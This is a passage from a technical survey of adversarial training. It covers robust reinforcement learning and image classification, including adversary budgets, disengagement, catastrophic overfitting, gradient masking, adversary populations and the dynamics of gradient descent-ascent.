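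The designer has to change the budget or the objective. Removing the heavy push from the budget makes careful walking the minimax policy again. A less drastic change is to keep the heavy push but limit how often the adversary can use it. With a limit of one episode in ten, careful walking has a worst-case average return of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, against 1.8 for walking fast and 1 for standing still. Changing the objective to reward the adversary for the protagonist's regret instead of its low return can also help, because a push that no policy can withstand then gives the adversary little reward.

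### Limits on how often and how quickly the adversary acts

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, apply a limit of this kind to single actions. At each time step the protagonist chooses an action a and the adversary chooses an action b. In the probabilistic version, the simulator carries out b with probability α and a otherwise. In the noisy version, it always carries out a blend of the two:

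executed action = (1 − α)·a + α·b

The number α is the budget, and at α = 0 both versions become ordinary reinforcement learning. The probabilistic version is like an occasional hard shove, and the noisy version is like a steady force such as extra weight.

Tessler and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper with α set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, using five random seeds per setting. They then removed the adversary and tested the policies on body masses not seen in training. In the probabilistic version, the return was highest for α between 0.1 and 0.15 and fell on either side of that range. The noisy version often did about as well, but its results showed no clear relation to α, and small changes in the settings could alter them radically.

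They then used α = 0.1 on other simulated robots without retuning it. Most of the resulting policies did better than ordinarily trained ones, even without disturbances. The exception was the pole balanced on a cart, where the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that settings chosen for the hopper may not suit another task, or that an adversary with this much control prevents the protagonist from balancing the pole at all. A cart that has to make constant small corrections may not tolerate one hostile action in ten, although the hopper did. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, but it shows that a designer cannot assume a good value of α for one task will be moderate in another.

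Part of the benefit on the hopper came from exploration. Reinforcement-learning programs usually add random noise to a policy's actions so that it tries new things. Training with the probabilistic adversary outperformed ordinary training on the hopper even without this noise. The improvement disappeared when Tessler and colleagues kept the adversarial objective but let the protagonist collect its experience undisturbed. Exploration may also explain why Pinto and colleagues' adversary improved undisturbed walking.

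A budget can also let the disturbance change too quickly. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, point out that the usual budget limits the size of a disturbance at each step but not its direction. A simulated wind can then blow hard to the south-east at one step and hard to the north-west at the next. They argue that guarding against such winds may make a policy too conservative. A robot can lean into a steady wind, but leaning is dangerous if the wind might suddenly reverse.

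They therefore add a second limit. If p(t) is the disturbance at step t, the adversary must satisfy

‖p(t)‖ ≤ ε and ‖p(t+1) − p(t)‖ ≤ ε̄

In most of the experiments, ε̄ is about a fifth of ε. Moving from one extreme to the other covers a distance of 2ε, so it takes at least ten steps. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect.

Every disturbance that satisfies both limits also satisfies the first, so adding the second limit cannot make the worst case worse. Yet adversaries trained with the second limit did more damage to an existing robust protagonist than adversaries trained with a looser limit, and in one illustration they tended to make the protagonist fall to one side. The adversaries with more freedom had evidently failed to find the most damaging disturbances available to them, so a larger budget can produce a less competent adversary. Liang and colleagues suggest that the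 second limit leaves fewer possibilities to search while still allowing the steady, one-sided pushes that are hardest to balance against.

Liang and colleagues also trained new protagonists against the restricted adversary. Under restricted attacks on observations, their average return was 45 per cent higher than that of the strongest alternative. However, each new protagonist was also trained against a weighted mixture of earlier adversaries. This mixture probably accounts for some of the gain, because one of the alternatives had trained against a restricted adversary without it. The evidence that the looser budget made the other robust methods too cautious is weaker. The clearest sign would have been markedly higher returns for the new protagonists without any attack, but their returns were broadly comparable with those of the other methods.

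### When every attempt has the same result

In the table of pushes, the heavy-push column has a zero for both kinds of walking. A robot that gets only heavy pushes scores the same whether it walks carefully or fast, so it cannot learn to walk carefully. If the zeros are there because the robot is still a beginner, and a skilled robot could survive the push, the minimax policy may be a good one that training never reaches.

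The effect is easiest to calculate when the reward is pass or fail, as it often is in training language models. The program makes G attempts at the same task, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and subtracts the group's average reward from each to get that attempt's advantage. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and the others have −0.125 each, so the update makes the successful behaviour more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight succeed.

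For independent attempts with a success rate of p, the probability that all of them agree is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | Wasted groups, G = 8 | Wasted groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 20% | 17% | almost none |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |

At a success rate of 1 per cent, the program needs about 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 attempts, for each group that carries any information. If the groups are larger, a smaller share of them is wasted, but each one takes proportionally more attempts. If the success rate is zero, changing the group size doesn't help.

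The formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p. A protagonist that wins 99 per cent of the time wastes as many groups as one that wins 1 per cent of the time, so an adversary that always loses stops the learning just as one that always wins does. In a zero-sum game this affects both players at once, since an adversary that wins all eight attempts gets eight equal rewards, which don't show which attack was best.

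A graded reward reduces the problem. The simulated walkers earn reward for moving forward, so a robot that takes three steps before falling scores higher than one that takes only one, whereas pass-or-fail scoring would give both the same score. The difference in reward is enough to guide a policy gradient, even if every episode ends in a fall.

### Generators facing a near-perfect discriminator

The same difficulty occurs in generative adversarial networks, where the generator is the learner and the discriminator is its opponent. If the discriminator becomes too good, the generator's gradient shrinks. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) set out to explain why the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves.

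In theory the opposite should happen. If real pictures have probability density P and generated ones have density Q, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

Against this discriminator, the generator's loss equals 2·JSD − 2·log 2. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 when they are identical to log 2 when they do not overlap. Training the discriminator almost to perfection before each generator update would therefore seem best, because the generator would then always lower an accurate measure of the difference.

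Pictures occupy very little of the space available to them. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, but a generator might produce it from only 100 random ones. Its pictures then lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions within that space. There is good evidence that real pictures also lie close to a surface of low dimension. Two such surfaces will almost never overlap over a sizeable area, just as two bent wires in a room may cross at a point but will not run along each other. A discriminator can therefore output exactly 1 on nearly all real pictures and 0 on nearly all generated ones, and be completely flat around each of them. The divergence is log 2 however close the surfaces are, so it no longer shows whether the generator is improving.

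The effect on the generator follows from the chain rule. Let g(z) be the picture that the generator makes from random numbers z, and let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the picture changes with the generator's parameters θ. The generator tries to lower the average of log(1 − D(g(z))), and the gradient for one picture is

∇θ log(1 − D(g(z))) = − J·∇ₓD / (1 − D)

For a perfect discriminator, D and its slope ∇ₓD are both zero at generated pictures, so the gradient is zero. Suppose the actual discriminator is within ε of the perfect one in both value and slope. The slope is then at most ε and the denominator is at least 1 − ε. If M is an upper limit on the typical size of J, the average gradient is smaller than

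M · ε / (1 − ε)

As the discriminator's error approaches zero, the generator's gradient does too. The designer therefore has to accept either an inaccurate discriminator or a generator that barely learns.

Arjovsky and Bottou checked the argument on an image generator trained for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100 per cent, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generated pictures were already very good. After 4,000 updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

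A common workaround is to have the generator raise log D instead. The gradient for one picture is then J·∇ₓD / D, which divides one number close to zero by another, so small errors in the discriminator can give the ratio almost any value. Arjovsky and Bottou show that if the errors in D and in its slope are independent Gaussian noise, the gradient follows a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradients did grow larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and applying them made the pictures noticeably worse.

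The theorem does not apply directly to a walking robot, because the robot's policy gradient uses recorded rewards and never passes through the adversary's network. In both cases, however, the opponent wins by so much that small changes in the learner do not change the result. This can happen even when the learner is close to success. Arjovsky and Bottou's generator could be producing almost perfect pictures and still receive no indication of how to improve them.

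### Disengagement in evolving populations

In simulated evolution, this state is called disengagement. A population learns by letting its better members reproduce more often, which only works if their scores differ. If every member loses every contest, all of them are equally likely to reproduce. Hillis's sorting networks stalled partly for the opposite reason, because nearly all of them passed the tests.

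Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, studied disengagement in a simple game between two populations, hosts and parasites. Each population had 25 members, and each member was a string of 100 bits, all zero at the start. When a host met a parasite, the string with more ones won. Each member played five randomly chosen opponents, and those with better results had more offspring, which were copies with occasional random changes. Selection used only the contest results, but the researchers could measure exactly how good each population was by counting the ones.

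The parasites had an advantage in mutation. A mutated bit became a one 75 per cent of the time in a parasite and 50 per cent of the time in a host. Mutation alone would therefore take the parasites towards 75 per cent ones and the hosts towards 50 per cent, and any further improvement had to come from selection.

In a run that the researchers describe as typical, both populations at first climbed well above the levels set by mutation. Between generations 150 and 175, and again from about 250 to 500, the parasites won every contest, so selection stopped and both populations fell back towards those levels. Even the parasites, which kept winning, lost most of the ones they had gained, because having more ones no longer helped them win. The gap between the populations persisted until an unusually large mutation happened to close it. When the researchers repeated the run with the same random numbers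 but rewarded parasites for winning slightly less often from generation 250 onwards, the second collapse did not occur.

Disengagement can thus destroy skills as well as prevent new ones. Without selection, a population deteriorates as it mutates, whereas a neural network does not change when its gradient is exactly zero. Noisy gradient updates could have a similar effect on a network, although this experiment cannot show that. Cartlidge and Bullock present individual runs and do not count how often disengagement occurred. They report that the pattern held over a range of mutation rates, and that larger populations or more opponents made disengagement less likely. Both changes raise the chance that some contest in each generation has a different result from the others, as larger groups do in pass-or-fail training.

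### Good policies that training does not reach

Too strong an adversary can also do harm while the protagonist still has a learning signal. Tessler and colleagues found a sign of this when they reversed their usual training ratio of several protagonist updates for each adversary update. For the probabilistic version, their theory implies that this reversal should not change the result. In practice, the more thoroughly trained adversary produced a worse protagonist, with α unchanged. They suggest this may be because the protagonist received fewer updates in the same training time, or because the stronger adversary made training settle sooner on a poor solution.

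*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) explains how the second could happen. It studies adversaries that falsify the protagonist's observations but may only report states that have the same best action as the true state. A policy that always takes the best action for the reported state therefore also takes the best action for the true state. It loses nothing under attack, so the best policy without an adversary is also the best policy against the strongest one. In this setting, standing still can never be the minimax answer if walking is possible.

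However, a policy gradient is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point, where no small change of parameters would raise the return. Li and colleagues prove a result of this kind for training against the strongest adversary. The gradient shrinks during training, down to a floor set by how far the adversary falls short of the strongest. The proof does not show that the stationary point is a good one.

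The adversary affects which stationary points exist. For example, a robot may have to pass from a shuffle through an unsteady half-stride to reach a full stride. If the three gaits earn returns of 3, 5 and 8 without an adversary, each change of gait raises the return. The strongest adversary cannot harm the shuffle or the full stride, but it easily topples a robot in the half-stride, so the returns become 3, 1 and 8. The full stride is still the best policy, but moving from the shuffle to the half-stride now lowers the return, so training stays with the shuffle. Li and colleagues describe the general effect as deep valleys that the adversary cuts into the landscape wherever policies are fragile. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies ended at a stationary point with a low return.

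They also compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary on four simulated robots. The table gives the average return without an attack, followed by the lowest average under six types of attack:

| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 |
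| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 |

Training against the strongest adversary raised the worst result on every robot, but it reduced the undisturbed return by between 32 and 72 per cent. On Ant, the attacks had almost no effect on the protagonist, largely because its return was already so low. On Hopper, one attack raised the average return from 2,101 to 3,156. The results vary a lot between episodes, but a policy that scores better with false readings than with true ones is probably not close to the best available.

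Good worst-case performance could still require these losses, because the special condition can hold only approximately for real robots, whose best motor command normally changes at least slightly with every change in state. To test their explanation, Li and colleagues kept the same limit on false readings but had the adversary look for the reading that most changed the protagonist's action probabilities, instead of trying to lower the return. This adversary disrupts the protagonist's behaviour without always choosing the most harmful disruption, so the valleys are shallower.

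Protagonists trained against the weaker adversary had higher returns, both undisturbed and under attack, than those trained against the strongest. The undisturbed return was about 75 per cent higher on Hopper, 104 per cent on Walker2d, 156 per cent on HalfCheetah and 113 per cent on Ant. The worst return under attack was higher by about 4, 173, 209 and 61 per cent, in the same order. If training against the strongest adversary had reached the minimax policy, no other policy could have had a better worst case within the same limit. The higher worst-case returns are therefore good evidence that much of the loss came from training's failure to reach that policy. On HalfCheetah and Ant, though, the undisturbed returns work out at only about 3,600, still far below those of ordinary training.

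The size of the loss also depends on how the two players are trained. On the same four robots, Zhang and colleagues trained protagonists without memory in turns with a learned adversary, and these protagonists lost only 14 to 30 per cent of their undisturbed return. The adversary was still learning too, so the protagonists probably did not face the strongest attack from the beginning.

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, controlled the strength of the attack directly. They trained simulated drones to fly around moving obstacles and tested them with false satellite positions. When the falsification was constant, the best of the existing robust methods completed only 20 to 24 per cent of missions, fewer than a policy with no robust training. A policy with some robust training completed 99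 to 100 per cent after further training on gradually stronger attacks. The training attacks followed a fixed gradient rule and differed from the test attacks, so the existing methods could have done poorly because they trained on the wrong kind of disturbance as easily as because they trained on one that was too strong. The new method also kept the protagonist's prediction errors similar from one stage to the next, so the gradual increase in strength may not be the only reason for its success.

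## What happens when the adversary is too weak or too narrow?

A weak adversary can leave the protagonist with high training scores and serious weaknesses. The protagonist may learn to counter only the attacks it meets. It may change so that the adversary's search fails, even though damaging attacks still exist. Or it may win so easily that both players stop learning. In each case the return J(μ, ν) against the training adversary is high, but e, the amount by which another adversary with the same budget could lower it, can be large.

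Image classification provides the cleanest evidence because researchers can give two attacks the same budget, a limit ε on the change to each pixel, and compare how well each one searches within it. These attacks follow fixed rules and do not learn, so the experiments isolate the effect of search quality but leave out the difficulties of training an adversary.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, treats the classifier's loss as if it changed in a straight line:

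L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL

The single-step attack δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL) is the most damaging change within the budget if the loss is linear in the input, but it may not be if the loss curves. Suppose one pixel can change by at most 8 brightness levels, and the loss is 0.2 at the original value, peaks at 2.8 after an increase of 4, and falls to 0.1 after an increase of 8. The loss slopes upwards at the original value, so the single-step attack adds the full 8 levels and ends up with a lower loss than it started with. Projected gradient descent, with steps of 2, reaches the peak and stays near it, because the slope reverses beyond the peak.

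The many-step attack takes more computation because every step requires another gradient calculation. In *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), training a classifier against a seven-step attack took 69 minutes, while training against a single-step attack took about 12. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to use the weaker attack if it produces an equally robust classifier.

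### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255. They then tested every classifier with a 50-step attack that restarted from ten random points. The table gives the share of pictures classified correctly:

| Training attack | Unaltered pictures | Under the 50-step attack |
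|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8, from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10, from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16, from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The zeros come from a sudden collapse partway through training. Over a couple of passes through the data, accuracy under the many-step attack falls to zero while accuracy under the single-step attack rises. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The classifier fails even on its training pictures when the attack changes, whereas in ordinary overfitting it does well on those pictures and badly on new ones.

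They suggest that the cause may be a lack of variety in the attacks. A single step from the original picture changes each pixel by −8, 0 or +8 levels, so the classifier can become robust only at those values. When they ran a many-step attack on a collapsed classifier, it tended to choose changes in between. A random start fills in these gaps and produces a robust classifier, even though the attack often falls short of the limit. A step of 16 uses the whole budget on every pixel but produces a useless classifier. It reopens the gaps because it overshoots the limit from any starting point within it, and the attack then cuts the change back to exactly −8 or +8.

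They conclude from these results that defenders do not need strong adversaries during training, but their table supports a weaker claim. The best single-step method matched the 45.80 per cent that Mądry and colleagues had reported for a different network, but it was nearly five points below their own seven-step classifier. On MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits, the two kinds of training came within about one point of each other. For small networks and a small pixel limit on that task, they could also calculate the exact share of pictures that the network would classify correctly under every allowed change. This share was 96.8 per cent after single-step training and 96.7 per cent after many-step training. Single-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least on an easy task.

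### Gradient masking

A classifier can defeat the single-step attack without becoming safer, and its training loss does not reveal the difference. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a sufficiently flexible network can bring the loss on attacked pictures close to zero in two ways. In the intended solution, no allowed change does any harm:

L(attacked picture) ≈ max over allowed changes of L ≈ 0

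In the degenerate solution, harmful changes exist but the attack does not find them:

L(attacked picture) ≪ max over allowed changes of L

The network reaches the degenerate solution by gradient masking, which means curving its loss surface near each image so that the gradient there points in a direction that doesn't help the adversary.

Tramèr and colleagues found it in a network that Kurakin and others had trained in earlier work against a single-step attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The pixel limit was 16 levels out of 256. They compared the network with one of the same design that had ordinary training, and these were the error rates:

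| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Someone who tested only with the training attack would think the network was almost as accurate under attack as without it. The attack in the last row uses half of its budget to move in a random direction away from the picture, then calculates a gradient. Against the adversarially trained network, this caused more errors than two gradient steps, so the gradients near the picture were worse than random directions for finding mistakes.

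The gradients were on average larger than in the ordinary network, unlike those of a generator facing a near-perfect discriminator, which vanish. However, adversarial training had made the attack itself worse, as well as teaching the network to resist it. The single-step attack now achieved only 7 per cent of the loss that a many-step attack could find, compared with 19 per cent on the ordinary network. The altered pictures also fooled other networks less often. An ordinary network misclassified 36.4 per cent of the pictures altered to fool the adversarially trained network, compared with about 42 to 44 per cent of those altered to fool other ordinary networks.

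Comparing a model's average loss under single-step and many-step attacks as it trains can expose masking. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the two losses started out similar but moved far apart during single-step training, while they stayed close throughout many-step training.

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy is to take some of the training attacks from other networks, trained beforehand and then frozen. The classifier cannot weaken these attacks by masking its own gradients, but the attacks also do not adapt when the classifier develops new weaknesses. With three such networks as sources, the worst error under attacks transferred from networks not used in training fell from 40.8 to 33.4 per cent, while the error on unaltered pictures rose from 22.0 to 24.2 per cent. Many-step attacks calculated on the classifier itself remained about as damaging as before.

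### What happens during the collapse

Later work has examined how catastrophic overfitting begins. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, before the collapse, a few training attacks start to lower the loss instead of raising it, as in the one-pixel example above. Penalizing these abnormal cases prevented the collapse, which is better evidence that they cause it than their early appearance alone. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed classifier has almost completely lost the features that several categories share, though this could as easily be a result of the collapse as a cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network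 learns to react to a hidden trigger.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed timeline. Pan trained a classifier with single-step attacks on CIFAR-10 and saved its parameters every 100 updates. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The cosine similarity between the single-step and many-step attack directions, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. By the end, the training attack was almost harmless, so the classifier was in effect training on unaltered pictures.

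The training program also kept a running average w̄ of the parameters w, which it updated at every step:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

After 100 updates the new parameters make up only about 5 per cent of this average, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in a straight line from the average to the collapsed parameters and measured the training loss and the robustness along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5 per cent, while accuracy under the ten-step attack fell by 69 to 77 per cent. The training loss is therefore nearly flat between the robust solution and the degenerate one, so minimising it does almost nothing to move the parameters back.

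*SORA* (2026) reviews existing remedies, which include random noise, extra penalties, step sizes that adapt during training and better starting points for the attack. Pan tests the classifier with a ten-step attack after every pass through the data, and resets its parameters to their running average if accuracy has dropped too far. Pan also adds penalties that keep the network's outputs on original and attacked pictures similar. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets but none did with them, and the classifiers trained with resets averaged 50.45 per cent accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the method scored 0.25 points higher than many-step training with roughly half the computation. Resets did not prevent collapse in plain single-step training without the penalties, because the running average eventually drifted too.

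The method still depends on a competent adversary, but uses it to check the classifier rather than train it. If that adversary is too weak, the check can miss a collapse. During the collapse here, accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86 per cent while accuracy against the ten-step attack disappeared.

### Networks that learn to attack pictures

Replacing the fixed rule with a learned adversary does not automatically solve these problems. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017) introduced neural networks that learn to turn a picture into an attack, and proposed exposing a classifier to a changing set of them. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained such a network G together with the classifier D. Their objective is

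min over D of max over G of the sum of L(D(x), y) + λ · L(D(x + ε·G(x)), y)

G's output lies between −1 and 1 for each pixel, so its changes stay within the usual budget ε. The weight λ balances unaltered and attacked pictures. Unlike projected gradient descent, G uses one set of parameters for all pictures and receives only the picture as input, not the classifier's gradients.

In these experiments the classifier tended to become too strong for G. When both networks took one step at a time, training could reach a point where G seemed unable to improve, although more steps would have made it stronger. Wang and Yu therefore gave G five gradient steps for each classifier update, and 25 on handwritten digits.

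Learning can stop when the classifier wins easily, even if the loss is graded. With two categories, let m be the classifier's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the size of its slope is 1/(1 + e^m), which is about 0.12 when m is 2 and 0.00005 when m is 10. On attacked pictures, the gradients of both networks include this slope as a factor, so when the classifier wins by a wide margin, both it and G learn almost nothing. Learning from pass-or-fail rewards also stops when every attempt succeeds. Projected gradient descent is less affected because it uses only the sign of each gradient, so even a tiny gradient produces a full step.

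Wang and Yu report that their method matches many-step training in robustness to attacks made without access to the classifier. Their design imitates this kind of attack, which is an easier test than one that uses the classifier's gradients. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) gives its attack network an input that depends on the current classifier, and reports better results than many-step training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) argues that the usual convolutional attack networks have so many parameters that they make the minimax problem too difficult, and instead trains a recurrent network to choose each step of an attack. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) warns that an attack network that sees a single image or its gradient may overfit, and adds a term to encourage varied attacks.

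### A single adversary or a population

A learned adversary can be too narrow even when its pushes are damaging. In the earlier game, a robot earns 10 for bracing against the correct side and 2 for bracing against the wrong one. We can add a wide stance that earns 7 against either push. If the only adversary always pushes from the left, the robot should brace left and earn 10. But an adversary from another training run may push from the right, and the robot would then earn 2. If the robot trains against both adversaries equally often, bracing left averages 6, so the wide stance is better.

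Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that standard adversary networks are prone to this problem. Such a network usually outputs one preferred push for each state, perhaps with random noise around it, so it cannot represent a strong wind that comes from the north in half of all episodes and from the south in the other half. Noise around a single push tends to cancel out over an episode, so it does not prepare the robot for a wind that persists.

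Each protagonist trained against one or more adversaries, which started from different random parameters. One adversary, chosen at random, played in each episode, and each adversary was updated only on the episodes it had played. The adversary's action was added to the protagonist's. Each component of the adversary's action was limited to 0.25, compared with 1 for the protagonist, and the adversary's limit was the same however many adversaries there were.

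To check for overfitting, they paired each protagonist with adversaries from other training runs. Protagonists with one adversary did well against their own and very badly against the others, even though every adversary had the same budget. Those with three did well against nearly all of them. Weaker adversaries could produce the same pattern, so Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the policies with no adversary, on eight new combinations of friction across the robot's body. These are the average returns over ten training runs:

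| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5592 | 2908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5664 | 3206 |
| Three adversaries | 1598 | 6046 | 3272 |
| Five adversaries | 1565 | 6406 | 3203 |
| Random mass and friction | 1636 | 3656 | 3613 |

The population helped a lot on Hopper and moderately on HalfCheetah. On Ant it made almost no difference, and five adversaries did no better than one. Random variation of mass and friction gave the best results on Hopper and Ant but the worst on HalfCheetah, where the policy had learned to do well on slippery floors at the expense of its performance on other floors. With a different friction range, random variation was the most robust method on HalfCheetah too.

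On a separate set of mass and friction changes, a single adversary slightly lowered Hopper's return, from 1,182 to 1,094. This seems to conflict with the benefit Pinto and colleagues found on the same robot. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest the difference may come from the hand-chosen points where Pinto's adversary could push.

They tried up to eleven adversaries on Hopper. Robustness rose with up to three adversaries and roughly declined after that. The total amount of experience was fixed, so with eleven adversaries each one played in only about 9 per cent of episodes. They suspect that the extra adversaries were undertrained and that the protagonist learned to exploit their mistakes, but they did not test this by giving every adversary the same amount of training. They also could not tell why populations help. A population may cover more kinds of disturbance, or may just be more likely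 to contain one strong adversary.

### Access to the protagonist's internal state

An adversary can also learn faster if it receives more information. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman let the adversary observe the protagonist's internal state as well as the state of the game. Depending on the version, the adversary saw the probabilities the protagonist gave to its actions, its estimate of its future return, or the activity inside its neural network. They call an adversary with this access white-box and one without it black-box.

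Showing the adversary the protagonist's internal state does not change which actions the adversary can take. If the protagonist is frozen and has no memory, seeing this state does not change the best possible attack either, because the protagonist computes it from the game state, which the adversary already sees. An ideal adversary could work out the internal state itself, but a real adversary has less to learn if it is given that state.

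Casper and colleagues trained adversaries against 20 frozen protagonists in a simulated football game. Adversaries given access to the protagonist's internal network activity did as well after 5 million time steps as black-box adversaries did after 50 million, and they continued to improve.

The gains from training against such adversaries were much smaller. On two simulated robots, Casper and colleagues compared ordinary training with training against groups of three black-box or three white-box adversaries. They trained 40 protagonists for each method and tested the 20 with the best final performance on 64 combinations of mass and friction. The average returns for ordinary, black-box and white-box training were 902, 914 and 1,019 on HalfCheetah, and 673, 645 and 716 on Hopper. Of the four comparisons between white-box training and the other methods, only the comparison with black-box training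 on Hopper was clearly significant, with a p-value of 0.009. The other p-values ranged from 0.085 to 0.111. Casper and colleagues call the improvements modest. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) presents the same football results but lists only attacks among its contributions.

### Does a stronger adversary always make the protagonist more robust?

The effect of training against a stronger adversary depends on whether it has a larger budget or uses the same budget more competently. A policy that is minimax for a larger budget keeps its guarantee against every adversary in the smaller one, but it may perform worse there, as the robot did when it stood still to allow for heavy pushes. When Wong and colleagues doubled the pixel limit in ImageNet training from 2 to 4 levels, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 60.90 to 55.45 per cent. Accuracy under attack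 was 43.43 per cent with the smaller limit and 30.18 per cent with the larger, but each classifier was tested at the limit used in its training, so these figures do not show which was more robust.

Making the adversary more competent within the same budget does not change the minimax policy, so if the protagonist becomes less robust, the cause must be how training searches for that policy. On CIFAR-10, training against the seven-step attack produced a more robust classifier than training against any of the single-step attacks. In Li and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, however, training against the strongest observation adversary gave a worse result than training against a less damaging one with the same limit.

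*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) found something similar on small artificial datasets. On two of them, a learned attack was weaker than projected gradient descent (PGD), yet the classifier trained against it resisted every tested attack better than the one trained against PGD. On a third, the PGD-trained classifier was slightly better at resisting PGD. This is weaker evidence than the robot experiments. Two of the three test attacks used the classifier's gradients, so gradient masking could have made the classifier look more robust than it was.

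## Why does co-training cycle, diverge or collapse, and what steadies it?

Co-training can fail to reach an equilibrium even when the budget is sensible and the protagonist and adversary are similarly competent. When a single network trains on a fixed loss, every small enough gradient step lowers that loss, so the loss measures progress. In co-training, each player's step changes the loss the other is optimizing. There may then be no quantity that improves throughout the run, and the players can circle a solution, drift away from it or settle on poor strategies.

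### One number for each player

Suppose the protagonist controls a single number x, the adversary controls a single number y, and the protagonist's cost is

f(x, y) = xy

The protagonist lowers f and the adversary raises it. The solution is x = y = 0, because if either number is 0 the cost is 0 whatever the other player does. The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players take a gradient step of size h at the same moment, the new values are

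x′ = x − hy

y′ = y + hx

Squaring both equations and adding them gives the new squared distance from the solution. The terms −2hxy and +2hxy cancel, which leaves

x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore takes the players further away. With h = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1 per cent per step, so after 100 steps it is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70 times its starting value. The distance itself has grown by about 64 per cent, since √2.70 ≈ 1.64. The players spiral outward, completing a full turn about every 63 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With h = 0.05, the players need 200 steps to cover the same angle, and the distance still grows by 28 per cent.

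The result changes if the players take turns, so that the adversary responds to the protagonist's new value:

x′ = x − hy

y′ = y + hx′

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that each step leaves x² + y² − hxy unchanged. With h = 0.1, the points that share a value of this quantity form an ellipse that is almost a circle, with its farthest point only about 5 per cent farther from the origin than its nearest. The players stay on this ellipse, so they neither escape nor converge. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that the same happens in larger games of this type, where x and y are lists of numbers and a matrix A sets the payoffs, provided the steps are not too large.

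For xy, the steps have to be smaller than 2 to avoid divergence. Pinto and colleagues' scheme makes many updates to one player before returning to the other. In this game a player's slope stays constant while the opponent is frozen, so n updates of size h amount to one update of size nh, and nh has to be smaller than 2. With h = 0.1, turns of 19 updates keep the players on an ellipse, and turns of 21 make them diverge.

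An extragradient step gets the players to the solution by looking ahead. Each player first computes where an ordinary step would lead, and then moves from its original position using the slope at that predicted point:

x′ = x − h(y + hx) = (1 − h²)x − hy

y′ = y + h(x − hy) = (1 − h²)y + hx

The cross terms cancel again, and the squared distance is multiplied by

(1 − h²)² + h² = 1 − h² + h⁴

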